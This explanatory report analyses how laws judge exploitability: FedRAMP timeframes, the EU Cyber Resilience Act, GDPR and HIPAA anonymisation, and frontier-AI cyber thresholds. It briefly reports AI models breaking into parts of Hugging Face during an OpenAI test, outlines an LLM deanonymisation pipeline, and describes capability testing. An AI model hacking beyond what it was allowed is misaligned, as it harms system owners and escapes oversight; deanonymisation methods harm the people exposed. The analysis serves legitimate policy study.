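FedRAMP's test for internet reachability is broader than CISA's question about exposure. A machine with no internet connection counts as internet-reachable if it processes data that came from the internet. In an SQL injection attack, for example, text that an attacker types into a web form becomes a command to a database inside the network. That database counts as internet-reachable even though outsiders cannot connect to it.

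These are the timeframes for Classes C and D in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026):

| Class and impact | Likely exploitable, internet-reachable | Likely exploitable, not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class C, N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| Class C, N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| Class C, N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| Class C, N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |
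| Class D, N5 | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| Class D, N4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| Class D, N3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| Class D, N2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

Classes A and B share a slower timetable, which allows 8, 32 and 64 days for flaws rated N4. Flaws rated N1 or N0 have no timeframe, and providers deal with them during routine operations as they see fit.

The period starts when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw, not when it discovers the flaw. By the end of the period, the provider should have reduced the flaw to a lower impact rating, which may take less work than eliminating it. A Class C provider that reduces an N5 flaw to N4 within two days has met the first target and then has to consider the N4 timeframe. The rule does not make clear whether that timeframe runs from the original evaluation or from a new one.

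#### One flaw, two deadlines

Suppose one agency uses a Class C service to collect documents from the public. A scanner finds a flaw in the program that converts uploaded files. The conversion machine has no internet connection, but the files come from a public web form, so the flaw is internet-reachable. An attacker could use the flaw to read most of the agency's documents, so the flaw is N4.

Anyone can upload a file without logging in, so the flaw is likely exploitable unless the provider can show that the attack would fail or that no one could automate it. The provider has four days to reduce the impact if it labels the flaw likely exploitable and 64 days if it does not. If the scanner finds the flaw on 7 December 2026 and the provider takes the recommended maximum of five days to evaluate it, the target date is 16 December or 14 February 2027, depending on the label.

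The exploitability label affects the timeframe far more than reachability does. If the flaw were likely exploitable but not reachable from the internet, the provider would have eight days. The timeframe also depends on the impact rating, which would rise to N5 if a second agency also stood to lose most of its documents. The two timeframes would then shrink to two days and 16 days.

The provider could also stop converting the vulnerable type of file. If that made the risk negligible, the flaw would be fully mitigated and no longer count as likely exploitable, so the provider could install the patch later. But if CISA lists the flaw in the KEV catalog, the provider should remediate it by CISA's due date even if it is fully mitigated.

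FedRAMP promised in its June notice that providers following its rules would meet the directive's timelines, but its recommended timeframes are sometimes longer. If the same flaw were on an agency's own server and gave an attacker total control, CISA's table would allow three days. The cloud provider could take nine days from detection, five to evaluate the flaw and four to act, and still follow every timeframe FedRAMP recommends. FedRAMP says CISA confirmed that FedRAMP's rules meet or exceed expectations, so CISA may accept the difference. FedRAMP also describes the timeframes as maximums and urges providers to act much faster.

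### What providers must do and what they should do

Providers must evaluate every flaw they detect for exploitability, internet reachability and impact. They must also apply the presumption about automation. At least once a month, they must report their work on flaws to FedRAMP and to every agency that uses the service, in a form that people can read. For each flaw, the report includes:

- when and how the provider found it, and when it finished the evaluation
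- whether it is likely exploitable and internet-reachable
- its past and current impact ratings, and the date of the next planned reduction
- whether it is overdue or likely to become so, with an explanation.

If a provider has not fully mitigated or remediated a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, the provider must classify the flaw as an accepted vulnerability and explain why.

The timeframes in the table are recommendations, as are those for evaluation: seven days for Class B, five for Class C and two for Class D. The rule on meeting CISA's due dates for KEV flaws also uses "should", but FedRAMP's June notice describes it as a requirement that applies unless there are valid technical reasons against it. A vulnerability counts as overdue even if the missed timeframe was only recommended. A provider that misses the four-day target in the example has therefore not broken a mandatory deadline,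 but it must report the flaw as overdue and explain itself to its customers.

This pressure depends on the exploitability label. If the provider's label is "no", the flaw in the example would not become overdue for 64 days. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review only overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2, so an agency following that advice might not look at the flaw before then. The monthly report would include the "no", but the reporting rules do not require the provider to explain it or include its evidence about automation. FedRAMP can demand more information during a review or investigation.

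Judging a flaw likely exploitable can bring more work as well as the shorter timeframe. Class C and D providers should treat an internet-reachable, likely exploitable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until they reduce it to N3. For a Class D service, the first report of an incident that serious is due within 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Federal News Network's commentary *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026) sums up the practical consequence as "Evidence buys time." In the example, evidence would give the provider 60 more days. The security firm Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports that critics fear companies will race to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure.

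### Most findings are harmless, but careless labels can cost a certification

FedRAMP attaches two notes to the duty to evaluate exploitability. In one, it calls most scanner findings harmless because an attack would typically need unrealistic circumstances. In the other, it warns that providers who regularly answer "not likely exploitable" without careful thought are more likely to suffer a damaging attack. Providers who answer this way recklessly or deliberately will also harm their certification.

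The notes are compatible, but together they make misconduct hard to recognize. A provider that labels 95% of its scanner findings "not likely exploitable" may be doing what FedRAMP expects. A reviewer would have to examine individual decisions to find out, and FedRAMP declines to recommend a specific method for checking them. The clearest evidence of a bad label would be an attack through the flaw, but even that wouldn't show whether the provider had been reckless or deliberate or had made an honest mistake.

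The reassuring note may also be a poor guide to flaws that AI models find. *Renee Dudley's Techdirt Profile* (Dudley, 2026) describes a slide from a Microsoft meeting in May, according to which Anthropic's Mythos model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. These severity ratings do not establish that attackers could exploit each bug in a particular service. Still, a provider has less reason to assume that most bugs on such a list are harmless than it would with an ordinary scanner's output.

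AI could also make some of the "unrealistic" circumstances realistic. An attack that requires exploiting three minor flaws in the right order may be too laborious for most people but not for an AI agent. FedRAMP partly covers this by recommending that providers consider how a flaw interacts with others they have already found.

### Dates and sanctions

From 7 December 2026, a new service must follow the rules to be certified. A service that is already certified can keep its certification during a grace period until 7 March 2027, but only under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that has not adopted the rules, as FedRAMP's *20x Deadlines* confirms. The original plan set the grace period to end in January 2028.

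FedRAMP has begun checking whether providers are ready. In July it required them to confirm within a week that they would adopt the rules by 7 December, as part of a test of whether they answer its emails. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded and 10 did not. The 10 included services from the large contractors Accenture Federal Services and CGI Federal. FedRAMP gave all 10 until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan or lose their certification the next day. In November it announced that it would use another such test to collect information on providers' progress.

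The July test is limited evidence of how FedRAMP will police judgments about exploitability, because it is much easier to prove that a provider did not answer an email than that it recklessly labeled a flaw's exploitability. Some companies say they lack the resources to fix dangerous flaws within days. SC Media reports that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded that companies unable to fix such flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies.

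FedRAMP has been less strict with a major supplier. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that it authorized a large Microsoft cloud product although the company had not fully explained how it protects sensitive data. FedRAMP's reviewers had complained in 2024 about missing security documentation. The authorization predates the new rules, but it is a reason to doubt that FedRAMP would revoke a major provider's certification over a disputed exploitability label.

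## Product-security and data-protection laws that ask what an attacker could do

CISA's directive and FedRAMP's rules concern the security of systems already in use. In the European Union, a judgment about what attackers could do will soon determine whether a manufacturer may put a product on sale. Duties under EU data-protection law have depended on a similar judgment since 1995, namely whether someone could identify the person a record is about.

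### Two triggers in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. It defines two kinds of dangerous flaw:

- An exploitable vulnerability has "the potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions".
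- An actively exploited vulnerability requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" on a system whose owner had not given permission.

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities. Their products must also "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

The reporting duty, which is triggered by observed attacks, began on 11 September 2026. The sales duty, which depends on a forecast, applies from 11 December 2027, like most of the act, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

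### Reporting begins with an attack

A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of becoming aware of active exploitation. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

Under the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, a manufacturer becomes "aware", and the time for reporting starts, once an initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its own product, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out that the EU's reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware, so manufacturers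 need their own records to prove it.

SCHUTZWERK also reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency does not consider a flaw actively exploited if an exploit has been published but nobody has observed an attack. An exploit that an AI model writes in a laboratory therefore creates no duty to report, even if it is reliable and costs little to produce.

The European trigger is broader than the original criteria for CISA's KEV catalog in that it requires neither a CVE number nor an available remedy. A manufacturer must therefore report an exploited flaw even when it doesn't know how to fix it.

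The term "malicious actor" could be hard to apply in cases involving AI. When AI models broke into parts of Hugging Face during the OpenAI test, it was not obvious that anyone involved was malicious. A manufacturer whose product had a flaw exploited in this way might still have to report a severe incident. That category includes incidents "capable of" leading to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network, so even the reporting rules depend to a small extent on predicting what could happen.

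### What makes a flaw exploitable in practice

The Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* state that the act does not require products to be free of all vulnerabilities. Some flaws are exploitable only in a laboratory or a simulation. According to the FAQs, relevant facts include how far the product loads or runs the vulnerable code, what access an attacker needs, and whether other protections block the attack.

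In one example, an attacker could bypass a smartphone's password check, but only by getting hold of the phone, opening it and using a laser to make a component malfunction. The manufacturer may conclude that this is not an exploitable vulnerability. In another, a Wi-Fi router contains a library with a memory flaw, but the router's software never calls the affected functions. The manufacturer may document the flaw without issuing a dedicated fix.

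The definition is in one way stricter than FedRAMP's, because it requires only the "potential" for effective use, not a likely attacker. But the FAQs let manufacturers match the threats they consider to the product's purpose. A product for critical infrastructure may have to withstand attacks by foreign states, while the manufacturer of a product for private consumers can typically assume a weaker attacker.

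### Whether cheap AI exploitation changes the conditions

Most of the facts in the FAQs' examples are about the product and its surroundings, such as whether a router ever calls a certain function or whether a laser can reach a phone in someone's pocket. A better AI model doesn't change these facts, so a manufacturer that relies on them has little reason to change its assessment when a new model comes out.

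An assessment that relies on the cost of skilled labor is much less reliable. Suppose attackers can reach a flaw in a home router over the internet, but adapting the attack to each router takes a specialist two weeks. The manufacturer concludes that nobody would put that much effort into attacking a household. If an AI agent can later do the same work overnight for a few dollars, the attack becomes practical even though the router hasn't changed.

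The router's flaw is exploitable now whether "operational conditions" means only the conditions in which the product operates or also includes the tools that attackers have. The FAQs give some support to the narrower reading, since they refer to the product's "operational environment" and do not mention attackers' skill or costs. That reading would not help the router's manufacturer, because nothing in the router's environment prevents the attack, so the flaw was exploitable even when the attack took a specialist two weeks. On the broader reading, the flaw became exploitable when the AI agent became available.

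Cheap exploitation by AI also weakens the case for treating consumer products more leniently, because criminals differ from foreign intelligence services partly in skill, and AI models can supply skill. The Commission's July guidance doesn't let manufacturers rely on their own tolerance for risk. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that they must assess risks against the regulation's requirements, regardless of cost or commercial strategy.

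### The sales judgment is fixed at the first sale

According to the FAQs, the sales duty applies at the moment a manufacturer places a product on the market. If someone discovers an exploitable flaw in a laptop already on a shop's shelf, the manufacturer doesn't have to fix the flaw before a customer buys the laptop, but it may have to provide an update as soon as the customer starts using the laptop.

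For software, this moment can come long before a particular customer gets a copy. Orrick reports that a version is placed on the market when it is first supplied, and later downloads of it do not count as new placements. An update counts as a new placement only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose.

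Suppose a company releases a photo editor on 1 February 2028. It knows about a flaw in the program, but has good evidence that no attacker could exploit it in practice. In June, a new AI model makes exploitation easy. In September, criminals start using the flaw. The company's duties would develop as follows:

- In February, it may sell the program, because the flaw is known but not exploitable.
- In June, the sales duty does not apply again, even to copies that customers download afterwards. The company must reassess the risk and remedy the flaw without delay, which the act requires throughout a support period of normally at least five years.
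- In September, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attacks.

If the AI model had already existed in February, the program might have broken the rules from the start, and the company would have to correct, withdraw or recall it. So the date when exploitation became practical can matter a great deal, but it may be hard to establish afterwards.

The Commission's reading is open to challenge because the requirement uses the phrase "made available on the market", which the act defines to include every commercial supply, not only the first. The FAQs rely on Article 13, which imposes the manufacturer's duty "when placing" a product on the market. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

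The act at least requires manufacturers to look for changes after the sale. They must test their products regularly and review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests is not enough. A new AI model that can exploit a class of flaws previously considered too difficult to attack would be a good reason to review them.

### Identifying people under the GDPR

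The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information. A company that labels a dataset anonymous is therefore making a forecast similar to the router manufacturer's, but about whether an attacker could put a name to a record.

The test in Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, covers all means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the organization that holds the data or by another person. Relevant factors include the cost and time required, the technology available when the organization processes the data, and technological developments.

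The Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this test in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to the federal government storing the IP addresses of visitors to its websites. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. The government could not match the addresses to names, but internet providers could. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it could legally get the providers' information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. They would not be personal data if identification was illegal or required "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power", so that the risk of identification was insignificant.

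A law against identifying people can therefore help their data count as anonymous. This limits how far *Breyer* can guide cybersecurity law, because a software flaw is still exploitable even though hacking is a crime. The court's reasoning about time, cost and labor applies much better to software flaws.

In 2025, the court considered whether the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to the commenters and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* describes.

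The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) confirmed that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient. For the data not to be personal, the codes must actually prevent the recipient from identifying people, including by cross-checking the data against other information. The Single Resolution Board still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that this duty applied when the board collected the data, and the board knew who the commenters were.

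### Language models as identifiers

Cross-checking written comments against other information used to take an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do it instead. They first gave an AI agent internet access and asked it to identify people from pseudonymous profiles on the forum Hacker News and from interview transcripts, which it did with high precision.

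They then built a system for matching people across two collections of text. It works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts details that could help identify each author, such as a job, a city or a hobby.
2. The system converts these details into numbers that represent their meaning, and searches the other collection for the most similar authors.
3. A language model compares the best candidates and rejects weak matches.

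To check the answers, the researchers needed pairs of profiles they already knew belonged to the same person. One dataset linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, using links the users had published. Another matched users across film discussion groups on Reddit. For the third, they split each user's Reddit history into an earlier and a later part and treated the two parts as different people.

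In the best case, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at the same precision. If each of 1,000 people had a true match, the system would make about 680 correct identifications and 76 wrong ones.

The rates may be lower for people who try to stay hidden, since someone who openly links two accounts probably isn't being careful about what they write. But an attacker no longer needs structured records like the film ratings used in the well-known earlier attack on Netflix data, because this system works on ordinary writing.

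*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) tests data prepared for release more directly, using interviews that Anthropic had published in December 2025. It reports that widely available models with web search linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, in some cases pointing to a single person.

### Data already labelled anonymous

If identifying people from anonymized data becomes reasonably likely, an organization that still holds the data must comply with the GDPR again, including requirements such as having a legal basis for keeping them. In 2007, the EU's data-protection regulators said, for example, that an organization storing data for ten years should consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth year, at which point the data could become personal.

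The experiments do not mean that every anonymised dataset counts as personal data. A table with the number of asthma patients in each region contains almost nothing a language model could use to identify someone. People are much easier to identify in collections of free text, such as interviews, complaints and support messages. Removing names from these texts offers little protection if the remaining details describe only one person.

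Even for these collections, the answer can depend on who has the data. After *EDPS v SRB*, a recipient might argue that its contract forbids identification and that it gives its staff no tools to attempt it. No one can make that argument about data on the public internet, where anyone can try to identify people. Relabelling the data also doesn't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

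### Expert certificates under US health-privacy law

The privacy rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives hospitals and insurers two ways to remove data from its protection. One, known as Safe Harbor, requires them to delete 18 types of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, and to have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient.

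The other is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could use the information, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify a patient. The expert must document the methods and results. Department of Health and Human Services guidance from 2012 sets no numerical limit for "very small" and requires no particular degree or certificate for experts.

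The rule does not require certifications to expire, but according to the guidance, some experts issue time-limited ones because technology and the availability of other data change. These experts estimate how computing power and access to data will develop, then choose a period during which the data should remain protected.

Suppose an expert certifies a hospital's monthly data releases for three years from January 2025. To continue the releases after January 2028, the hospital needs an expert to examine whether future ones require stronger protection. According to the guidance, the end of the period does not imply that data already released are no longer adequately protected. Expiry therefore prompts a new review for a continuing series of releases but does little to protect a dataset that the hospital published once. The three-year period also depends on the expert's forecast in 2025, which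 may not have allowed for AI agents that can search the web and compare thousands of people.

Safe Harbor is even less sensitive to new technology. Under the guidance, knowing about studies of re-identification does not by itself give an organization "actual knowledge" that someone would use those methods on its data. The department did not expect organizations to assume that every recipient had the researchers' abilities. That was reasonable in 2012, but it is much less reasonable when a widely available AI model provides those abilities.

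### Who has to prove it, and whose abilities count

These laws mostly require the organization that benefits from a reassuring answer to justify it. The HIPAA expert must document the analysis, and the GDPR requires organizations that process personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must keep their risk assessments for at least ten years and show them to the authorities on request. Manufacturers that followed an officially recognized EU standard would be presumed to comply, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu no such standard was available by late July 2026, so until one is, each manufacturer has to defend its own reasoning about exploitability.

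In court, the party that says identification is possible may have to prove it. In *Southern Illinoisan v. Illinois Department of Public Health* (2006), a newspaper requested records of childhood cancer cases by type, date and postal code. The state refused, arguing that the records would identify the patients. Its expert, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, had identified 18 of 20 people in a test. The Illinois Supreme Court still ordered the release, partly because the state had not shown that the general public could do what Sweeney did.

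The UK's data-protection regulator uses a similar standard, the "motivated intruder". The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and can use the internet, libraries and ordinary investigative methods. They have no specialist skills, such as hacking, and do not commit crimes.

Both standards exclude the exceptional expert. This made sense when few people had such skills and those who did had little reason to use them on a stranger's records, but an ordinary person with an AI agent can now do some of the expert's work. A court applying the Illinois reasoning today could therefore reach the opposite result on the same records, though its ruling would protect only data that had not yet been released.

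## Duties that depend on how well an AI model can hack

Product-security and data-protection laws require organizations to assess what an attacker could do to one product or dataset. Under rules for frontier AI models, the most capable ones, the developer has to assess what a model could do to any system, usually before release, when few people outside the company have used it.

### The threshold in Executive Order 14409

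Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified testing process to identify covered frontier models, whose cyber capabilities pass a set threshold. According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting officials who include the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

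The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, classifying each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that under that reading nobody outside government can catch the director's errors.

The order also provides for a voluntary framework, which lets a developer do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
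2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, which are meant to include organizations that protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period therefore comes before a limited release to partners, and the public release may be much later. The order also directs CISA to help agencies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. A high test score indicates that a model is useful to defenders as well as dangerous.

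The order contains no score, list of tests or definition of the threshold. It requires agencies to "develop and maintain" the process, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets this to mean that the process will change as models improve. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that would be covered in 2026 might not be covered in 2028, even if it could still break into the same systems.

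### What the government has disclosed

The White House announced on 3 August that its AI framework was finished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework, which is unclassified, although the benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. On 9 September, a coalition of AI policy advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, starting with which models the framework covers.

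The government has therefore disclosed who decides and what kind of ability counts, but not what result would meet the threshold. An outsider cannot tell whether the threshold is writing one working exploit or taking over a defended company network without help.

### Compulsion outside the order

The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory license. But the government can still use other powers, such as export controls, which the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, ten days after the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that this removed the public's access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch in July.

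The center, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The sequence of events supports this, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI agreed to the limited release, which the company described as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. The center accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

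The two episodes show that a judgment about a model's cyber capabilities can have binding consequences, even though the order's threshold has none of its own. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing has to consider both facts. Neither episode shows how the threshold works, because the agencies had until 1 August to finish it.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities, including cybersecurity risks, during training and deployment, and an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee then check that the monitoring works. Companies should also make sure their models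 do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. None of its published terms make a control depend on the NSA's threshold, so they don't show where that threshold is or how the government uses it.

In December the six companies agreed that each should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its own cyber threshold, but would need a different measure to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

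### The EU's presumption based on computing power

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test covers general ability as well as hacking.

Since general ability is hard to measure, the act uses a presumption. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

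compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption does not apply. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, and the presumption does apply.

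A company can do this calculation before training starts, and an auditor can check it afterwards. But the result is a poor guide to hacking ability, because a smaller model trained intensively on exploit writing could be more dangerous than a larger one. The act addresses such cases by allowing the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the quality of the training data and the number of users.

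A provider that wants to rebut the presumption goes through these steps:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may submit arguments that this model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission examines the arguments. If they are not sufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk.

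Evidence that a model is bad at hacking would not be enough to show that it poses no systemic risk, because systemic risk also covers other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A provider would have a better case if its model used a great deal of compute to predict the weather from text reports and performed poorly at everything else. The provider loses if the evidence is unclear, as under FedRAMP's presumption about automation.

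### How the EU code treats cyber offence

Once a model is in the group, its provider must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers can show compliance through the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Those that do not sign it, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means.

Cyber offence is one of four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those that become possible because a model makes hacking easier for people with little skill. The code's examples include the automated discovery of flaws and the generation of exploits.

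A signatory therefore cannot skip the assessment just because its model seems harmless. It must define tiers of risk based on what models can do, state which tiers are acceptable, and leave a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests. The signatory chooses where the tiers begin, but the EU's AI Office can challenge the choice. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

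### California makes companies keep to their own thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU figure. The act's main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would fall under the EU presumption but not the California law.

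SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does in response. The law itself sets no threshold for cyber capabilities. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose one company promises in its framework to vet every customer for any model that can take over a well-defended office network on its own. Its newest model does this in testing, and the company releases it without vetting anyone. The company has broken California law, although the law doesn't itself require companies to vet customers. A competitor that promises vetting only for a model that can shut down a national power grid can release a model as capable as the first company's to anyone without breaking its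 promise.

The law therefore gives a company some reason to write a high or vague threshold. The main check on this is publication, which lets customers, journalists and legislators compare frameworks. A company can legally relax its threshold later, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days, which makes the change harder to hide.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the EU code's account of cyber offence. SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. A $2 billion attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step would seem to fall outside this definition, but the EU code covers the help a model gives in such an attack.

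### New York's amended law

New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed this prohibition, and the legislature enacted them in 2026.

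The amended act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Who sets the cyber threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Score in classified cyber tests | NSA director | Voluntary early access for the government |
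| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Provider, subject to challenge by the AI Office | Mandatory evaluation, risk reduction and reporting |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Developer | Mandatory compliance with its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same approach as California | Developer | As in California, with faster incident reports |

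Only the executive order covers models based on their hacking ability. The other three cover models based on size or general ability, and the company uses the forecast about hacking later, when it decides which safeguards the model needs.

### How a company decides that a model has crossed the line

Companies use different terms, but the decision usually follows the same steps. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example.

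1. The company describes the dangerous ability in words. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.
2. It chooses tests that stand in for the ability, such as hacking puzzles or simulated company networks, and the score at which it will start to worry.
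3. Staff try to get the model's best performance. They give it tools and several attempts, and use a version that does not refuse to hack. Otherwise a low score may only reflect a poor setup.
4. If the model reaches the warning score, experts examine it more closely and test it on harder or more realistic tasks.
5. An internal group reviews the evidence and recommends a classification. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership makes the decision.
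6. If the model is over the line, the company checks whether its safeguards are sufficient before release. These could include vetting users or blocking requests for exploits.

Turning the test score into the description in words takes the most judgment, because a model that solves 90% of hacking puzzles may still fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion. A better tool may also let a model solve a puzzle it previously failed.

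### "Shown to be capable" and "cannot be ruled out"

Tests often don't clearly show whether a model has a particular hacking ability, so whether safeguards apply depends on which answer the company has to prove. Under a "shown to be capable" standard, safeguards apply once the ability is proven, while under a "cannot be ruled out" standard, they apply until its absence is proven.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at breaking into half of all networks of a certain kind. It tests the model on 20 simulated networks, and the model gets into eight, or 40%. With so few networks, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The true rate could be above or below one half. The company has not shown that the model is over the line, and has not ruled it out either. The same calculation for every possible result gives:

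| Networks breached out of 20 | Conclusion | "Shown to be capable" | "Cannot be ruled out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Below the threshold | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 6 to 14 | Unclear | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 15 to 20 | Above the threshold | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The standard determines the outcome for nine of the 21 possible results. It also affects how much testing a company wants to do. A company that needs to rule out the danger has a reason to test more. If the model got into 80 of 200 networks, for example, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%, and the company could rule the ability out. But if safeguards apply only after proof of danger, a company that wants to avoid them has a reason to test less.

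More tests reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. They do not help if the simulated networks are easier or harder than real ones, or if users later find a way to make the model perform better.

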